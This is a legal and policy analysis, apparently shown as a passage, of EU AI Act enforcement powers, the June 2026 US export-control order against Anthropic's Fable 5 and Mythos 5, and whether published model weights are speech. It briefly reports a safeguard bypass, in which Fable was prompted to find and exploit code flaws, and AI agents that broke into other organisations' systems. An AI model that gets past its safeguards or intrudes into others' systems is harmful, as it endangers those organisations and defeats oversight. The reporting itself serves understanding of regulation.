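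The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Under a binding offer, the provider avoids a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission gets specific safeguards without having to prove its case.

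### The disputed power to issue interim orders

The procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", which is the closest the EU comes to a power to block a release. The Commission can order these measures only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it has made a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act. It doesn't have to carry out an evaluation first.

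CCIA Europe argues that the power is unlawful. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the law it implements, and the association says the AI Act and the EU's general law on market surveillance allow interim measures only against AI systems, not models. Uuk calls the power indispensable, because a failure in one model can spread quickly to every company that builds on it.

The legal objection to interim orders is serious. The regulation rests on two provisions that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings, and neither mentions interim orders. The Act provides for requests where the regulation provides for an order. Disobeying an interim order also isn't among the four kinds of conduct that can bring a fine under Article 101, so the Commission would have to impose a fine for the infringement behind the order or present the order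 as a request under Article 93.

CCIA Europe's complaint that providers have no right to a hearing is weaker, because *Article 94* of the Act already gives them the procedural rights that companies have under market surveillance law. These include at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, although an authority can postpone the hearing in an emergency.

The Commission can also use the interim power only before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. Uuk criticised this limit as arbitrary in the draft. On a literal reading, a Commission that opens proceedings too early loses its fastest tool just as it begins to examine the case in depth.

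### Fines, procedure and the courts

Article 101, as published by the European Commission, sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for four failures: infringing the Act, failing to respond properly to a request for information, not complying with a measure requested under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

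Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failures over information and access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. He may have carried the figures over from Article 99, which sets them for misleading information given to national authorities and testing bodies about AI systems. Christoph puts 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, and 1% would be about a third of that. Because Article 101 sets the same maximum for both kinds of failure, a company can't reduce its maximum fine by hiding a document to avoid a finding on its safety duties.

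The Act is vague about how to put pressure on a company that keeps refusing to comply. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", normally a charge for each day of delay, but doesn't state when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. Uuk asked the Commission to fix this in the procedural regulation, but the Commission did not.

That regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission changed several points after consulting on the March draft.

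| Issue | March 2026 draft | What critics wanted | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer the Commission's findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |
| Employee-level access to the model | Included | CCIA Europe: limit access | Included |
| Experts' conflicts of interest | No declaration | Uuk: public declarations | Declaration required |
| Provider's view of an expert | No formal objection | CCIA Europe: right to object | Provider can submit reasoned observations |
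| Interim measures | Only before proceedings open | CCIA Europe: delete; Uuk: extend | Only before proceedings open |

A fining case begins when the Commission opens proceedings. The Commission later sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider can reply in up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can usually read the full file. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

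A provider can challenge a decision before the EU's General Court within two months. Under the EU treaties, bringing a case doesn't suspend the decision, so a company ordered to restrict a model would have to comply unless it persuaded the court to suspend the order. A provider could probably challenge a Commission "request" too, even if the Commission argued that it wasn't a challengeable decision, because a provider that ignores a request can be fined.

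### Staff and a wider remit

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. They face developers that release new models several times a year. The research organisation Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not cover quite the same jobs, but the gap is wide even so. Outside experts can help with testing, but they can't easily replace the officials who decide what a test result means in law.

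The Office's workload also grew in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026). As Christoph described the text during negotiations, it makes the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example of the first group.

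This change might make it easier for the Commission to act against a company's dangerous chatbot than against the model behind it. According to a Council of the EU paper on the proposal, the Commission would enforce these rules using the measures in EU market surveillance law, and national authorities would help, for instance with on-site investigations. The Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal also apply readily to AI systems. The Commission would still need Article 93 to act against the model itself.

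### Use of the powers since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

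The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was describing the powers in general and didn't threaten any particular model. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

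In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models that were still in testing.

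The Commission may next open a formal investigation. In early December Bloomberg reported that it was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports the Commission's response that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had used only the mildest of them against the two companies.

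### Dialogue first or formal powers first

The European Commission calls the AI Office's technical talks with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks aren't sufficient. This is a reasonable way for a small office to learn how frontier models work. Engineers may speak more freely when lawyers aren't reviewing what they say, and a company can fix a fault in days if nobody is arguing about whether the fault broke the law.

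Christoph argued in May 2026 for using the powers early and visibly. He pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against large platforms within months. None led to a fine in the first year, but he believes they taught companies to take the law seriously. If talks produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid a confrontation.

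Others doubt that even formal requests achieve much. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Uuk calling such requests a necessary first step that can't enforce the Act alone. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares a provider can always reply that it has solved the problem or moved on to a different model. He would rather have regulators spell out what they can require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until it is safe. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the powers are adequate but the Office lacks political backing, money and expertise.

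The record so far supports the critics on information-gathering. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May 2026. That failure occurred during the year of cooperative talks. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came in October, about three months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. Article 101 is another reason to move faster, because its penalty for misleading information applies to answers to a formal request. A company that misleads the Commission in informal talks therefore runs a much smaller risk. The AI Office could continue its technical conversations and still send the important factual questions as a formal request within days of an incident.

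An early recall is much harder to justify than an evaluation. Without an evaluation, the Commission would have little evidence that a recall was proportionate, and losing its first major case in court could make the power harder to use later against a more dangerous model. Evaluating a frontier model under Article 92 would put more pressure on providers than further letters and give the Commission the evidence it needs to request safeguards under Article 93.

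## US export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government took two frontier models offline seven weeks before the European Commission could enforce its rules on AI models. It used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a law meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from hostile countries. The Commerce Department applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

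The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June 2026. No court has ruled on whether they were lawful.

### How an export comes to need a licence

The Regulations apply to almost all goods, software and technology (together called "items") in the United States, and to American items that have already gone abroad. The main exclusion is published material. The Act defines "technology" narrowly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Instructions for casting a jet engine blade count as technology, but a history of aviation doesn't.

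Most items can leave the country without a licence. One source of licence requirements is the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code and reasons for control. An exporter finds the item's code and checks whether those reasons apply to the destination. For example, a high-end AI chip needs a licence for China but not for Britain. BIS added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the list in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but the government never enforced that rule.

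A seller can also need a licence because of what the buyer plans to do with an item, even if the item isn't on the list. For example, a company normally needs no licence to sell ordinary office laptops to a shop in Shanghai, but it does need one if it knows that the laptops are for a Chinese military-intelligence unit.

Under section 734.13 of the Regulations, releasing technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows restricted chip designs to a colleague from India who is a foreign person, that counts as an export to India.

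To change the control list, BIS has to publish a regulation, and it often invites public comments. An is-informed letter requires neither step, and BIS sends it privately to the company. As Rozenshtein notes, BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A company that receives one can apply for a licence, but the exports covered by the letter are illegal until BIS grants it.

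### From release to worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defending computer systems.

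Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with the letter to Anthropic.

In the letter, which arrived on 12 June, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any foreign person "wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick gave no reasons but threatened criminal and civil penalties.

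Under the Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. That maximum applies to each violation, and Anthropic said the model had hundreds of millions of users.

The order did not prohibit Anthropic from serving American customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A provider that verified nationality at sign-up could have kept serving Americans, and Commerce would have had no obvious way to stop it under export law.

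### Two accounts of the danger

The government never published its technical case. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version, which Rozenshtein relays. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the bypass, that it amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or pull the model. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. There was good reason for concern, because Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of safeguards.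 Anyone who got past all of them would have had something close to Mythos 5.

Anthropic described the bypass as far less serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, says the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any bypass. After working with the government and Amazon for two more weeks, the company disclosed that Fable had also written code exploiting one flaw. But every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Before the release, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of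 dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that every company's models have narrow weaknesses, so removing a model for each one would halt all new releases.

Anthropic has the better evidence about the reported technique, because it named the other models and what they could do. If a Chinese model could write the same exploit, keeping Fable from Chinese spies gained the United States little in this case. But the comparison doesn't show how much more a skilled attacker might have done with Fable using the same technique. Officials with a day to decide may have feared that it would work on harder targets, but they haven't published any evidence that it would. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

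The government and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, so a political motive is hard to rule out. Rasser argues that the process failed even if the government's technical case was sound, because nobody had a trusted way to check one company's claim about another's product.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. In a second letter, sent on 26 June and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the approved organisations operate and defend critical US infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

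Fable 5 remained subject to export controls even though it had more safeguards than Mythos. That makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, because it knew the name of every organisation on the Mythos list, whereas almost anyone could open a Fable account.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to the older Opus 4.8.

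Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry

Some of this continued work Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The order began as a block and ended with Anthropic accepting something close to conditions on future releases. No legal text for those conditions has been published, so outsiders can't tell what would breach them.

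### The two provisions Commerce cited

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, and on section 744.22 of the Regulations.

Section 4817(b)(1) lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It lists informing a person of a licence requirement as an example of such a control, so an is-informed letter is a proper way to use the section. But the section covers only technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had gone through that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

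Kessler's testimony in July suggests that Commerce had not taken the steps that section 4817 requires before anyone sends an is-informed letter. He told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and needed none, and contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. He may well be right about is-informed letters in general, but that doesn't explain how Commerce could skip the section 4817 steps.

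The definition of technology causes another difficulty. It covers information only if someone needs it to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified that item in his letter. The firm also believes this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

Section 744.22 fits better in one respect, because it applies to any item subject to the Regulations, whether or not the item is on the control list. BIS can use it to require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks Fable's reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk.

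The order went far beyond those countries, covering a hospital in Denmark as well as a Russian intelligence agency. Commerce could reply that an order limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Russian agent can open an account in Denmark under a false name. That is a good reason to make the provider check identities, but a weak one for requiring a licence worldwide. According to Mayer Brown, nobody had previously used these grounds for a worldwide licence requirement.

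### One prompt from Canada

Both provisions also require an export. Suppose a Canadian developer in Toronto works for an American company and asks Fable 5 why a document-drafting program keeps crashing. The question goes to a server in the United States, where the model runs, and a few paragraphs of text come back.

| Possible export | What happens | Problem for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They stay on the server | Nothing has left the country |
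| Use of the model | The developer gets an answer but no weights or code | BIS has long advised that remote use is not an export |
| The answer | Text crosses the border | Advice about a drafting program is not technology for a controlled item |

BIS gave that advice in three published opinions. In 2009 it advised that supplying computing power through the cloud is not subject to the Regulations. In 2011 it applied the same reasoning to cloud companies whose foreign administrators may see customers' data, and it reaffirmed its position in 2014. Another law firm's analysis, Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that people abroad can use software on an American server as long as they can't download it and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. The developer in Toronto meets all those conditions. BIS can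 change its mind about an advisory opinion, but companies have built cloud businesses on these three, and all were still on its website after the order.

Suppose the same developer, still legally a foreign person, sends the prompt while visiting California. Nothing crosses the border, so Commerce has to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answer but not its weights, architecture or source code.

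Section 734.13 also excludes object code, the machine-readable version of a program, from deemed exports. An American company can therefore give the visiting developer a complete program in object code without making a deemed export, so it would be strange to count a few paragraphs written by that program as one. The exclusion doesn't apply if the developer is in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. In that case, the developer has to rely on the fact that Anthropic sent no code.

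Commerce's best reply probably rests on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on many answers from a stronger one. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving unlimited access is a little like handing over the model. The essay responds that skilled people can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the Regulations don't treat that possibility as a release. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be easier. But asking one question about a crashing program doesn't reproduce any of the model, so the distillation argument supports limiting mass querying, not banning every foreign user.

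Rozenshtein also suggests that individual answers could count as technology. If the developer had asked for a working cyberattack and Fable had supplied it, information needed to use a controlled item might have crossed the border. Commerce would then have a much stronger case. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and didn't mention particular kinds of answer.

A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend. But it would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, and the company might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

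### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order in Washington on 23 June. Its Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued that no classification on the control list covers access to a hosted model. That argument would not have been enough by itself, because section 744.22 doesn't depend on the list. Legion also argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Act.

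Anthropic didn't join the suit. It was negotiating with the government and told reporters it was grateful for the administration's help in resolving the matter. Legion dropped the case once the models were available again. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, warned that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

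Legion's case would have been difficult even if it had continued. People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court strike down a decision that is arbitrary or badly explained. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts export control decisions from this review. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules. A court can still hear a claim that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress gave BIS.

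Anyone who claims that an agency exceeded its powers has to show a clear violation. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made such a claim after Commerce put it on the export blacklist over alleged forced labour. It argued that the Act didn't allow a listing for human rights reasons. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was unlikely to win because it could not point to a clear prohibition.

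Under that test, uncertainty about the law helps the government. Legion could have shown that BIS had never treated remote use as an export and that the Regulations weigh against doing so, but the government would have needed to show only that the Act didn't plainly forbid its reading. Legion might have had a stronger argument that the government failed to follow section 4817's process, since the statute sets out what the government must do. Even then, the government could have relied on section 744.22 instead.

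The government hasn't given up the power. S&P Global reports that Kessler, asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, pointed to the "tools" BIS can use to restrict a model if its developer skips the voluntary process in the June executive order. A developer deciding whether to accept a voluntary review therefore has to consider that it might get another letter, and can't rely on a court to lift it quickly.

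### The missing power over remote access

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the Regulations. The bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacked the power to require a licence for remote use. The bill doesn't prove this, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. Still, the House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS could already impose that requirement through an ordinary is-informed letter. The bill would settle whether BIS has this power, but Commerce would still have to decide which models to control and for whom.

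Chinese companies had been renting remote access to American AI chips in other countries' data centres, which let them use chips that they could not import. Under a BIS interim rule in force since 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at a little under 16,000 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

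This rule avoids much of the legal trouble that the Anthropic order raised. The licence requirement applies to the chips, which are physical goods shipped to a data centre. BIS doesn't have to argue that logging in from Shanghai is an export, because the remote use is what the buyer plans to do with the chips. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn BIS's old position on cloud services.

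The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as covering chips and servers. The law firms' summaries mention no licence requirement for someone who sends prompts to a hosted model. The rule's main change for models is that BIS formally removed the control list entry for model weights. It also removed the legal definition of "model weights", according to Gayed's investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

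BIS could still control a model by adding a new entry to the list. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category, 0Y521, in which BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that developers would know in advance which models need a licence. BIS could instead send another private letter under section 744.22, and the developer would again learn of the requirement only when the letter arrived.

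## Why control is weakest over published weights

Export controls work best on a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers. Once the developer publishes them, an order no longer affects the copies people have downloaded, and US export rules largely stop applying to the files. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall a released open-weight model.

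Published weights can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit home connection can download in about 67 minutes. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model of that size, people could have downloaded complete copies within the 90 minutes that Commerce gave Anthropic.

### The exclusion for published software

The Export Administration Regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 734.7 Published*) exclude unclassified technology or software once it "has been made available to the public" and anyone who receives it is free to pass it on. Posting it on a public website is one of the listed ways to make it available.

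An is-informed letter can require a licence only for items that the Regulations cover. After a developer has posted its weights, a letter can no longer control them, and other people can normally send the same file abroad without a licence. A release may not count as publication if the developer gives the weights only to approved researchers or forbids recipients to pass the files on, because either condition restricts further dissemination.

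It is less clear whether Commerce could require a licence before the first upload. The weights are unpublished until then, and BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Posting the weights therefore exports and publishes them at once. Commerce could argue that the exclusion covers only what "has been" published, and that the first upload therefore needs a licence.

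BIS's past guidance weighs against that reading. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a set of questions and answers, includes one about whether a scientist needs a licence to send a paper to a foreign journal. The answer is no, because the rules don't cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". A developer who posts weights for everyone could claim the same treatment.

The exclusion also has two exceptions, which keep certain published software and files under the Regulations. One covers certain encryption software, and the other covers computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS guidance quoted in the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* requires a licence before anyone posts such a gun file online. BIS would have had much less need for the gun exception if every first upload already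 required a licence.

A letter forbidding a developer to upload its weights would therefore have a weak legal basis under the present text. But BIS could add a third exception, for weights above a stated level of capability, without consulting the public first. The word "unclassified" is less useful to the government, because the executive order on classification generally lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which wouldn't cover a private company's weights.

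### The one American control written for weights

The only control BIS has written specifically for weights, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, did not cover published weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS used the amount of computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

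The threshold also rose with the best open-weight model. As the National Law Review explains, the rule didn't control any model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one. If a developer had published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would have needed no licence, even though that was three times the original threshold. A company could also have trained the published model further in private, using up to a quarter of the computation originally used to train it, and exported the result without a licence.

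Control over closed weights was broad. The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, covered weights produced in foreign data centres that used controlled American chips. Cloud companies that helped certain foreign customers train a controlled model were to ask whether the customer planned to export it. The security guidelines for data centres ended with an exemption for "intentional publication" of weights, data or code.

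An American developer would thus have needed a licence to send its weights to one Indian company, but not to publish them for the whole world. This distinction is reasonable if the main worry is theft or a quiet sale to a rival, since few companies would give away an expensive model to avoid applying for a licence, but it makes little sense as a way to keep a dangerous model from criminals. BIS's stated reason, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, was that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". In 2024 the NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to keep monitoring them against set thresholds.

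The control never applied in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called this a rescission, but the rule stayed in the Regulations until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* removed it in November 2026.

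The Trump administration also left open-weight models out of its voluntary review of new models. In August 2026, officials told AI companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the review (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

### Four fights over dangerous files

A new US control on publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it happens. No court has decided whether weights are speech, but courts have heard cases about publishing encryption programs, bomb secrets and gun designs.

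In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The US government classed encryption as a weapon and required a licence. Bernstein complained that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" (quoted in Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). A federal court in California agreed that his source code was speech. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that result because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no proper route to a court. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. Mark and Scher read the opinion as denying protection to object code, but the judges left that question open.

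Peter Junger, a law professor, won a similar ruling from the Sixth Circuit in 2000. He wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his students. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which musicians use to communicate even though most people can't read it. But they also held that the government could regulate code because of what it does, and sent the case back to a lower court to weigh that against what code communicates.

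The government's clearest success in blocking publication came in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had drawn on public material and interviews, but the judge accepted that publication could cause grave and irreversible harm. Six months later a local newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. The order could no longer keep that information secret, and the government dropped the case.

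The dispute over gun files lasted longer. At the end of 2012 a company called Defense Distributed posted designs for 3D-printable guns. The State Department advised it to take them down, saying that posting them was an export to foreigners. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2019) recounts what followed. The company sued, and the government argued that the files were the "functional equivalent" of weapons because a printer could turn them into a gun automatically. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. It relied on the public interest in national security and didn't decide whether the files were speech.

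In July 2018 the government settled and gave the company permission to publish. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later. The Washington court suspended the permission and cancelled it in 2019, because the State Department had skipped required steps and hadn't explained its change of mind. The company says it had posted the files as soon as the permission arrived. Control of the files later moved to the Commerce Department, and since May 2021 the gun exception in section 734.7 has applied to them.

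### Are weights speech?

A researcher who publishes weights gives other researchers information they can't get by asking the model questions. They can look inside it for hidden behaviour, check a developer's claims and repeat its experiments. On this view it doesn't matter that nobody can read billions of numbers directly, since the musical score in Junger is protected even though most people can't read music. It also doesn't matter much that a machine produced the numbers. In 2011 the Supreme Court treated the sale of pharmacies' prescription records as speech, although no one had written those records to express an idea.

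The case against First Amendment protection for weights starts with the fact that most people download them to run them, as they would any other program. An automatic process set the numbers, and even the developer can't find an idea by looking at them. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Weights do resemble object code more than they resemble Snuffle's source code, which Bernstein wrote for other people to read.

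The government would surely also compare weights with gun files. The comparison fits how weights operate, since a computer runs them without anyone needing to understand them. It fits the danger less well, because a gun file is used to make a gun, while a general-purpose model is used mostly for harmless work.

Courts may well settle on a middle position. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting the program or linking to it because the order targeted what the program did.

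| How a court treats weights | What the government would have to show | What happens to a licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fully protected speech | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm from publication | A general rule probably fails; an order against one model needs very strong evidence |
| Speech that also has a function | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and no wider restriction than necessary | A narrow rule based on dangerous capabilities could survive |
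| A functional object | A rational reason | It survives the First Amendment but must still fit export law |

The outcome of a close case could depend on the licensing procedure. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required licensing officials to decide quickly, go to court themselves if they wanted to forbid a film, and get a prompt ruling. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a system for approving model releases if it has similar safeguards. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system because it is unclear whether weights are speech.

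Lutnick's unexplained letter to Anthropic would do badly on this test, because the export statute bars the ordinary kind of court challenge. A similar letter to a developer about to publish its weights would rely on a weak reading of the exclusion and on the kind of open-ended discretion that the judges rejected in *Bernstein*. A published rule with a capability threshold, a short deadline and a right to a quick hearing would be much easier to defend.

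### What an EU recall could require

European law has no general exclusion for published weights. The Commission can make a request under Article 93 to the provider of an open-weight model, and the provider risks a fine if it ignores the request. The Commission could reasonably ask it to:

- delete the files from its own website and its accounts on hosting sites
- ask other sites to remove their copies
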